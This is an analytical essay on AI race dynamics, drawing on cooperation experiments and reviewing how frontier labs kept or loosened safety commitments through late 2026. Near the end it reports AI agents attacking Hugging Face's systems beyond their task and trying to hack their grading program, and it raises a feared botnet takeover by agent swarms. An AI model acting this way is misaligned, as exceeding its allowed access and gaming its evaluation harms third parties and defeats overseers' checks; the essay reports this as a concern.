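In the 2013 model, the leader can work out how careful to be only because it knows exactly how much the runner-up minds losing. A real lab would have to guess this from what its rival says and does. The models also mostly leave out doubts about promises. LaCroix and Mohseni assume that everyone who promises to follow a norm does so, and Han and colleagues assume that a team always notices when its partner has cheated.

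## Whether shared goals and promises change how rivals behave

The race models make assumptions about how rivals feel about one another and whether they keep their promises. Psychologists and economists have studied both questions in real people, in settings ranging from a boys' summer camp to games played for small sums of money. Almost none of the participants were companies, so the findings need some adapting before they can be applied to a frontier lab.

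### Rivals with a job to do together

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif took 22 boys, aged about eleven, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) explain in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that the boys had never met, but all came from settled, middle-class Protestant families and did well at school. They spent the first week in two separate groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and then met in a tournament with prizes only for the winning side. Despite their common religion and similar upbringing, the groups were soon raiding each other's cabins.

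The staff tried bringing the groups together for meals, a film and fireworks, but the boys used these occasions to trade insults. The staff had more success with a series of superordinate goals, Sherif's term for aims that both groups care about and neither can reach alone. The water supply failed, and everyone had to look for the fault. The truck that fetched the food wouldn't start, so the boys pulled it with their tug-of-war rope.

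Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* reports that, at the height of the conflict, the boys named hardly any friends from the other side. After the joint tasks, boys from the other side made up 23% of the friends named by one group and 36% of those named by the other. The harshest judgements, such as that all of the others were "stinkers", fell from 21% to 1.5% of one group's ratings and from 36.5% to 6% of the other's. A single task was not enough, as the groups at first went back to quarrelling once they had solved the problem together.

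Avoiding an AI catastrophe is a superordinate goal by this definition, because one careful lab can't prevent it while the others are careless. But a catastrophe is easier to ignore than thirst, because labs can put off worrying about it until after the next launch. The boys also didn't have to cooperate until their tournament was over, whereas labs would have to work together on safety while competing for the same customers. The clearest change was in how the boys felt about one another, and in the formal race model, lower enmity helps a good deal when one lab is well ahead but very little when two are level.

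Sherif expected little from talks between leaders alone, because a leader who departs too far from the group's views loses its support, but he thought a compelling common task would let leaders take bolder steps. He had found in 1949 that a common enemy unites rival groups, but he didn't use this method in 1954 because it leads to larger conflicts. American labs that joined forces to beat China would be using the same method.

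The psychologist Gina Perry later interviewed some of the boys and staff, and the study's reputation has suffered. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) describes adults who inflated scores to increase the rivalry, supplied the matches for burning a flag and took photographs during raids. The adults had picked athletic boys, expecting them to be more competitive. At an earlier camp, in 1953, staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. Sherif eventually wrote that study off as a failure.

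These criticisms weaken the claim that competition alone turns ordinary boys into enemies. The adults also stopped encouraging the quarrel when the joint tasks began, so some of the reconciliation may be due to that. The result comes from a single pair of groups.

The failed 1953 experiment may be more relevant to AI labs than the famous 1954 success. Platow and Hunter (2014) point out in *Necessarily collectivistic* that the boys in 1953 had made friends before the staff divided them, and that they later competed in a spirit of sportsmanship. Tyerman and Spencer (1983) reported something similar in a scout troop whose members already knew one another. Many AI researchers have worked together or moved between labs, so they resemble the boys of 1953 more than those of 1954. But such ties do not always prevent a race. Anthropic's founders knew their former colleagues at OpenAI very well, and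 the two companies still race each other.

The psychologist Lutfy Diab tried to repeat the study in Lebanon with 18 boys from Beirut, putting both Christians and Muslims in each team. The boys fought by team, and sharing a faith with some of their opponents did not restrain them. According to *Applications and Extensions of Realistic Conflict Theory*, by McKenzie and Twose, Diab had to abandon the study because the hostility became dangerous. We therefore don't know whether joint tasks would have reconciled the teams, but hostility can become dangerous before anyone has tried them. McKenzie and Twose also describe a laboratory study from 1978 in which working together made groups like each other more, particularly if they succeeded at the task and had not competed before, whereas frontier labs have been competing for years.

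### People who identify with the whole world

The boys gained a common aim when a truck broke down. Buchan, Brewer and colleagues (2011), in *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, asked whether people who already have a broad moral outlook behave differently. They ran a game with more than a thousand members of the public in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran.

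Each person divided ten tokens among a private account, a local pool and a world pool. The experimenters doubled contributions to the local pool and shared them among four people. They tripled contributions to the world pool and shared them among twelve people from different countries. A token given to the world pool became three tokens but returned only a quarter of a token to the giver. Someone who cared only about their own earnings would have kept all ten.

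People who said they identified strongly with the world as a whole gave more to the world pool, even after allowing for what they expected others to give. Their outlook seems to have changed what they wanted (their payoffs in the tables) as well as how far they trusted other people. Of all the experiments, this one most directly supports the idea that a shared value can change behaviour.

But Buchan and colleagues measured people's outlook without changing it, so we can't conclude that teaching executives to identify with humanity would make them more generous. The sums in the game were also small, and nobody won anything for finishing with more tokens than the others, whereas a lab that holds back gives up money and may also fall behind its rivals.

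Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, members of the same team, later reported in *Global Social Identity Predicts Cooperation at Local, National, and Global Levels* that people who identify with all of humanity support local and national goals just as strongly as global ones. This suggests that an engineer could feel deeply attached to humanity and still work every weekend to help one company beat another, so identifying with humanity may not be enough to slow a race.

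### Talk, fines and promises

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent years testing this claim. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could make promises, groups that could punish one another and groups that could do both.

In the basic game, eight people at separate terminals each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. They could invest each token for a fixed return of five cents or put it into a common pool, where the return fell as the group put more in, much as each extra boat on a fishing ground reduces everybody's catch. In some versions, the players could talk before each round, but their agreements weren't binding. In others, they could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents. Standard game theory predicts that neither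 option will change how people play, because players can break their promises freely, and punishing a cheat costs the punisher money while everyone shares the benefit.

The results below come from *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, in which Ostrom (1998) summarised the whole series.

| Tokens and rules | Share of maximum earnings | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| **10 tokens, no talk** | 37% | – |
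| **10 tokens, talk before each round** | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| **25 tokens, no talk** | −3% | – |
| **25 tokens, talk before each round** | 62% | 13% |
| **25 tokens, fines without talk** | 39% before fines and fees | – |
| **25 tokens, one talk, then fines** | 85% before fines and fees, 69% after | – |
| **25 tokens, group agreed its own fines** | 93% | 4% |
| **25 tokens, group agreed no fines** | 56% | 42% |

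Contrary to Hobbes, most of these players kept promises they could have profited from breaking. When someone cheated, the others could see only that the group's total investment was too high, so they scolded the unknown culprit ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and this was often enough to stop the cheating.

When players could fine each other but not talk, they were barely better off, because the fines and fees wiped out the gain. A few players who had been fined took revenge on whoever they suspected of fining them. Groups that chose their own penalties got the best results, but this comparison is weak because only six groups had the choice, and the four that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with than the two that didn't.

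Later experiments also suggest that talk works better than fines. In a 2010 study in *Science*, players moved avatars around a screen to collect tokens. A report on the study was titled *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* goes further, reporting that punishment by other players raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not players could also make agreements. The order of punishment and agreement may matter too. In a 2021 experiment where the most productive plan conflicted with equal treatment, groups with a history of punishing each other were much less likely to reach an agreement afterwards. Labs of different sizes would face a similar conflict over who should slow down most.

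Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of many such experiments found that letting people talk raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (*d* = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can talk cooperates more than about 84% of people who can't. Talking face to face had a much bigger effect (*d* = 1.21) than written messages (*d* = 0.46), so a meeting between chief executives should achieve more than an exchange of open letters.

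Researchers disagree about why talking makes people more likely to cooperate. It might make them feel that they belong to one group, or it might remind them of a norm, such as keeping one's word. Bicchieri (2002) argues for norms in *Covenants without Swords*, which discusses games played only once, where cheating can't be punished in later rounds. If Bicchieri is right, labs need to make specific promises to each other, but they don't need to feel like a single community. A norm of promise-keeping may then affect their behavior more than any shared vision of the future.

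### From players to companies

In *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her Nobel lecture, Ostrom concludes that isolated, anonymous people overharvest shared resources. Some of her research applies to frontier AI labs, whose heads know who their rivals are, can talk to them, and can expect to deal with them for years.

The stakes are less comparable. Raising them from 10 tokens to 25 increased the proportion of broken promises from 5% to 13%, and an AI lab's temptation is many millions of times greater. Even the experimental rates leave little margin. If each of a lab's three leading rivals independently broke its promise 5% of the time, all three would keep their promises 86% of the time. At 13%, they would do so 66% of the time, just short of the two-thirds that the illustrative assurance game required. One player's overuse also reduced the others' returns only in part,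 whereas in a close AI race a single cheat might take the lead.

Cheating is also harder to detect among labs. Players in Ostrom's experiments always learned the group's total, so they knew within minutes that somebody had cheated. Labs have no such total, so a company could train a more capable model in secret for months, and its rivals might find out only when the model went on sale.

In games of this kind, groups are also considerably more competitive towards other groups than individuals are towards other individuals (*d* = 0.77), according to a 2003 review of 130 comparisons by Tim Wildschut and colleagues. Members expect the other group to be greedy, and they can excuse their own greed as loyalty. In experiments where students ran imaginary firms, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found in 2004 that two firms sometimes held back production together without discussing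 it, but markets with four or five firms never did. There are four leading AI labs, so they probably can't rely on unspoken restraint and will have to talk, within whatever limits competition law sets.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Ostrom's players could work out exactly how much use the pool could sustain. In a 2012 experiment on climate negotiations, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how players behave without such knowledge. They put 400 students into groups of ten, and each group had to contribute enough to a common fund to avert a disaster that would cost every member money. The players could propose a target and announce pledges before paying.

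Most groups contributed enough to prevent the disaster when they knew how much was needed. Uncertainty about the severity of the disaster made little difference. But when the amount needed could be anywhere within a wide range, contributions fell so sharply that disaster became almost certain, even though the players had talked about targets and made pledges as before.

Uncertainty about a threshold can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the players' values stay the same. Suppose a disaster would cost each of ten players €15, and €100 in total will prevent it. If everyone else pays €10, you should too, because holding back even one euro will cost you €15. This is an assurance game. Now suppose the necessary total is equally likely to be anywhere between €50 and €150. Holding back one euro raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs you 15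 cents on average, so you keep the euro. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, because keeping the euro costs the group €1.50 on average, and all ten players would be better off if everyone paid.

Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI model becomes able to cause a catastrophe, so a lab can always tell itself that one more step is probably safe. A shared value could still help if each lab counted the harm to everyone as its own. Otherwise, labs need a better, though not perfect, idea of where the threshold lies. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could still avert disaster when the range of possible thresholds was narrow. The labs could also agree on an artificial line, such as a test that every model must pass before release. That would make cheating easier to define, but each lab would still be tempted to cross the line slightly, knowing that this might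 do no harm.

In another experiment, published in 2016, Barrett and Dannenberg tested "pledge and review", the approach of the Paris climate agreement, in which countries choose their own pledges and then review each other's performance. The prospect of a review led groups to set higher targets and players to pledge more, but it hardly changed what they paid. If AI labs publish safety commitments and comment on one another's, the commitments may likewise improve without the labs behaving any better. But companies, unlike the students in the experiment, have customers, staff and regulators who may punish a broken pledge.

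### Where cooperation held

Five conditions helped players to cooperate. Frontier labs meet some of them better than others.

| Condition | Effect in the experiments | Position of the labs |
|---|---|---|
| **Talk** | A large gain, greatest face to face | Available, within competition law |
| **Repeated dealing** | Let players rebuke a cheat, who often then complied | Present, unless a lab expects its next model to settle the race |
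| **Visible conduct** | Let players notice a broken promise quickly | Partial, since rivals see products but not training |
| **A known threshold** | Made each player's contribution decisive | Missing |
| **Sanctions** | Worked best when players had agreed on them; little use without talk | Usually missing from public promises |

Seeing what rivals do matters most for the labs, because repeated dealing and sanctions both depend on it. A lab can't rebuke or fine a rival for cheating it hasn't noticed. Discussion is also less effective when conduct is hidden. When experimenters limited what players could see of one another's actions, groups found it harder to devise rules that worked, even though they could still discuss them.

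## What AI companies promised and what they kept

Most players in Ostrom's experiments kept promises they could have profited from breaking. It is harder to tell whether AI companies have kept theirs, because much of what they do is secret and their promises are often loosely worded. They have made several joint pledges since 2023, as well as individual ones, and outsiders have checked some of them.

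### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run the model. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

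*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, at 13% (4 points).

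The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some of the eleven hardly train models of their own, and any company has good reason to keep the details of its security secret. So the low scores don't prove that the weights are easy to steal, but they do mean that neither the public nor rival companies can tell. If a careful lab's model leaks, even the least careful developer could use it.

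Companies that signed early tended to score higher. The six top scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all signed in the first round, and each got at least 60%. Factors other than sincerity could explain this pattern. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. The promises also suit companies that build large models better than companies that mostly use models built by others. In addition, the six top scorers make up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. Two of the 30 indicators cover participation in such a forum, so membership probably earned them points.

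A more serious limitation is that Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, and just one of the eight commitments requires them to publish anything. A company got no point for keeping a promise without disclosing it, but could get one for describing something it would have done anyway. The scores therefore can't show whether the pledge changed companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they have done about each commitment six months after signing.

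The wording was also lenient. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it required little of a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders. For the September signers, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. None of the eight commitments involves slowing down, so OpenAI could score 83% while developing AI as fast as any competitor.

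### Seoul

The next joint pledge did include a promise to hold back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a written policy on what level of risk it would treat as intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also made a unilateral commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't do this.

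The framework was due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so outsiders could see who was late. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signers had published a policy, including all four leading American labs. The signers without one included Mistral, Samsung, IBM and all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

Some of the companies that published frameworks did so grudgingly. xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only future models, then took six months to publish a final version it had promised within three. Google had a framework, but in March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google, which had called the early version experimental, said it was keeping its commitments.

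A published policy is also not necessarily a good one. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave none of them more than 35%. Each company sets its own thresholds for the promise not to develop a model, and nothing in the pledge prevents it from setting the intolerable level of risk just above that of its next model.

### Washington and Paris

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a further accord at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess them,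 and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already promised or were already taking some of these steps. But all four leading labs signed, and an auditor who reports to the board could at least give a worried director evidence to act on.

A different group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French president Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes six governments and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The declaration stayed open for new endorsements, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments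 and nine companies. It added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and no longer included Japan's Sakana AI.

Google and xAI are on neither list, so only two of the four leading labs signed. Meta, China and the United States also stayed out, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). These absences matter more than they would for most pledges because, if one defector can restart the race, a promise from half the leading labs gives each of them little reason to hold back.

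The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, even during training. They also agreed to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that admits no outside testers could claim to have complied. They committed in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. To put this into practice, they recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, sharing timely information about serious incidents and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

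The declaration has no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement. Even the aim of verification seems to have been unsettled. The word is among the urgent priorities in the Dutch text and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but it is missing from the Canadian version. Eight companies visibly missed the Seoul deadline, but without a deadline in the Paris Call, it will be much harder to say in a year's time who kept it.

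### OpenAI and Google rewrite their terms

Companies have sometimes promised more on their own than they would in a group. The boldest example is OpenAI's 2018 charter, which offers to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI has not yet done this for any rival. Anthropic probably counts as a safety-conscious project if any company does, but the two companies are level, so OpenAI can say that no such rival has come close to AGI before it. The clause doesn't cover a tie and could help most when one lab is clearly ahead.

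In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had disbanded the team a few days earlier.

OpenAI's first frontier safety framework, published in December 2023, ruled out releasing models above a set level of risk. In April 2025, the company revised the framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

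This clause makes sense for one lab in an assurance game, but less sense for a whole industry. If every framework had such a clause, one careless release by any developer could lead every lab to loosen its safeguards while still following its own policy. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, when it had a commercial reason to decide they were not.

In February 2025, Google withdrew its promise not to pursue certain AI applications, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. It had published the list of applications in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and the Google executive James Manyika said that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, guided by "core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". Google thus justified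 dropping one value by appealing to others, and treated winning the competition as a moral aim.

Google's 2018 list was clear enough that anyone could see when the company changed course. Google replaced it with a promise to weigh benefits against foreseeable risks, and it would be hard to show that the company had broken that promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), introduced in September 2023, was the most detailed attempt by any lab to bind itself in advance. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the company had to protect it to the standard of the next level before going further. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would have to pause training until the safeguards caught up.

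Anthropic changed the policy several times. The most relevant changes concern what it would do if it could not provide the safeguards in time.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic would do without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | September 2023 | Pause, except perhaps in an emergency such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly |
| **2.0** | October 2024 | Restrict its models or pause, but possibly lower the required safeguards if a rival had passed the same threshold without them |
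| **3.0** | February 2026 | Publish an account of the risk; meet the full standard if confident that relevant rivals were doing so |

Under the first two versions of its policy, Anthropic did much of what it had promised. In May 2025, it activated its third level of safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also disclosed small lapses in the policy's public log. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

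Other changes look less innocent. Eight days before activating the third level, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to stop. It called this a minor revision, and perhaps it was, since hardly any company could stop a determined expert on its own staff. But Anthropic relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, which is a reason to question the change.

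### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

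Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It could have kept the policy's old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of passing, but it decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

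In an appendix, Anthropic makes what it calls competitor-contingent commitments. It will follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would also delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

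Anthropic replaced a mostly unilateral commitment with a conditional one, which has no effect until somebody believes its conditions are met. Two labs that had both made this promise but doubted each other could keep racing without either breaking its word. To stop, they would need some outside assurance, such as an inspector both trust. The condition about leading has a similar weakness now that Anthropic and OpenAI are about level, since each can believe it isn't ahead.

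Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of its risk assessments and approve the reviewers. The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

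Anthropic's table of thresholds shows how its own plans differ from its industry-wide standards. The company is firmest about the threshold it has already dealt with, which covers models that could help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. There, it expects to meet its industry-wide standard continuously. The standard is much more demanding for models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress. Under it, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold is a list of projects, such as logging and analysing all its critical development work.

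### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic's main defence is that the world may become less safe if a careful developer stops alone, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

A rough calculation shows when a lab's leaving the race would reduce the risk. Suppose four labs each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of eight. If one leaves, the other three take over its customers, grow faster and each add another half a point. The total falls only to 7.5 points, and the lab that left has given up its whole business. If that lab had been twice as careful as the others and added only one point, its departure would raise the total from 7 to 7.5, so it should stay.

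The argument is therefore sound for a lab that really is more careful than its rivals, as long as they expand when it leaves. But almost any lab can believe it is the careful one. If all four labs believe it, they all carry on, even though the risk would disappear if they all stopped. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when one lab does, so pausing alone helps a little.

A lab could also pause without leaving the industry. It could stop training more capable models for some months while still selling and studying the ones it has. It would lose ground to competitors, but it could continue its safety research.

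### Leading by example

Anthropic's second defence is that its promises improved other companies' behaviour, even though it later changed those promises. It calls this a "race to the top". Amodei uses the phrase to mean showing that a responsible practice is possible, then letting competition for staff, customers and good publicity push others to adopt it. He stresses that it doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

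His best example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one of the few concrete accounts of how a company could adopt a rival's value without anyone enforcing it. It also fits Millidge's point that competition preserves values that help whoever holds them.

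Anthropic points out that OpenAI adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within three months and Google DeepMind did so within eight, and that the idea has since shaped laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because METR had been promoting such policies and the British government asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023. But Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, and the Seoul commitments would probably have taken a different form without a company's framework as an example.

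Companies can also follow each other in loosening their commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival went without them. In February 2025, Google wrote in its framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them too, and OpenAI added its adjustment clause that April. Within about six months, three leading labs had given themselves room to do less, whether they were copying one another or responding to the same pressure.

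This is roughly what the mechanism should produce. Candidates and customers reward practices they can see, and a lab benefits from these when it gains more in reputation than it gives up. A lab that pauses and loses its lead gives up far more. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Other companies can copy the leader's speed as well as its care. He argues that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record vindicates the strategy overall. Nobody can check the second claim directly, because we would need to know how the other labs would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed.

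### What changing a promise does to trust

Critics of version 3.0 say that if a company drops a promise when it becomes inconvenient, its next promise is less credible. Suppose rivals think there is a 70% chance that a lab is reliable and keeps nine out of ten inconvenient promises, and a 30% chance that it is unreliable and keeps three out of ten. They should then expect it to keep its next such promise with a probability of 72%, just above the two-thirds needed to make care the better choice in the illustrative assurance game. If the lab breaks that promise, the chance that it is reliable falls to 25% and the probability that it will keep the next one falls to 45%, which is low enough to make racing the better choice for its rivals.

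The loss is smaller if a reliable lab would have dropped the promise too. Anthropic's old policy required it to pause if it couldn't build the safeguards, and any company can pause without help. That weakens the argument Anthropic's defenders can make, that this was such a case because no company could have built defences against the most capable states by itself. Anthropic had changed its view of whether pausing would do any good.

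Anthropic also says it had not yet faced a situation where it would have to stop while others carried on, so strictly speaking it did not break the promise. But it may have been getting close. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its latest model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. The company may have acted in good faith, fixing a badly designed rule before it mattered, or it may have changed the rule because it was starting to constrain it. Rivals can't tell which from outside, so the effect on their confidence is much the same.

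Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change and publishing its reasons. Everyone now knows not to count on it to stop alone, whereas a lab that quietly reinterpreted its thresholds would mislead its rivals.

### The promises that held

Companies have mostly kept promises to publish policies, run tests and build safeguards they could afford. Anthropic's newer goals are of this kind. Under version 3.0, it publishes a roadmap of safety projects, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. One goal was to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished an automated system for this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.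 It published the first report in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is long and detailed, and includes a section on the limitations of its argument.

These are real gains in safety, and some are expensive. But they don't require a company to let a rival overtake it, and Anthropic could reasonably expect to meet these goals when it set them. Deadlines also helped. Most of the clearest cases of promises kept or missed, from the Seoul frameworks to this roadmap, involve a named document or test and a date.

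Companies have been much worse at keeping promises to give up a lead or a market. OpenAI didn't give its team the computing power it had promised, Google took back its pledge on weapons, and Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional before that promise was tested. OpenAI's charter still has its clause on assisting a rival, mainly because nobody has invoked it.

Companies sometimes hold back without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports Amodei saying that the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this as a pause in general release,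 which leaves Anthropic free to keep training models and using them internally. Still, it is a real delay by a company with a close rival, which the race models would not lead us to expect.

The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than those models assume. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have taken the pause as a sign of a powerful model, or of a company less likely to suffer a disastrous accident. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, so it had a reputation to repair. Whatever its motive, Anthropic can end the pause when it chooses, so OpenAI would be unwise to plan its own releases around it.

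## The September 2026 agreement to slow down

Most promises AI companies made before autumn 2026 did not mention speed. On 12 September 2026, leading figures at Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said, within nine hours of each other, that AI development should go more slowly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, summed up their new stance as "safety over growth", even at a cost. If rivals that share a value they rank above growth can stop racing voluntarily, there should have been some sign of it in the following months.

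### What Amodei proposed

The day began when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, days after one of the company's researchers resigned with a public warning. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because labs were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attacks had nothing to do with the task OpenAI had set, and the agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

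In 2023, he had seen little point in slowing down. The models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compared studying them to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show how training can go wrong, so he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators check its finished models and how it trains them. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons,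 would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on RSI harder still.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. According to Parekh, he estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. By that estimate, his first two steps could gain a year at most, and the longer delay he hopes for depends on China.

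Companies would also give up less under the plan than the phrase "safety over growth" implies. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If all labs slow down together, none has to let the others overtake it, so a lab could support the plan while still caring a great deal about winning.

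### What the others endorsed

Elon Musk replied an hour later with "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk added that he considered AGI a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. Neither remark committed xAI to any of the steps.

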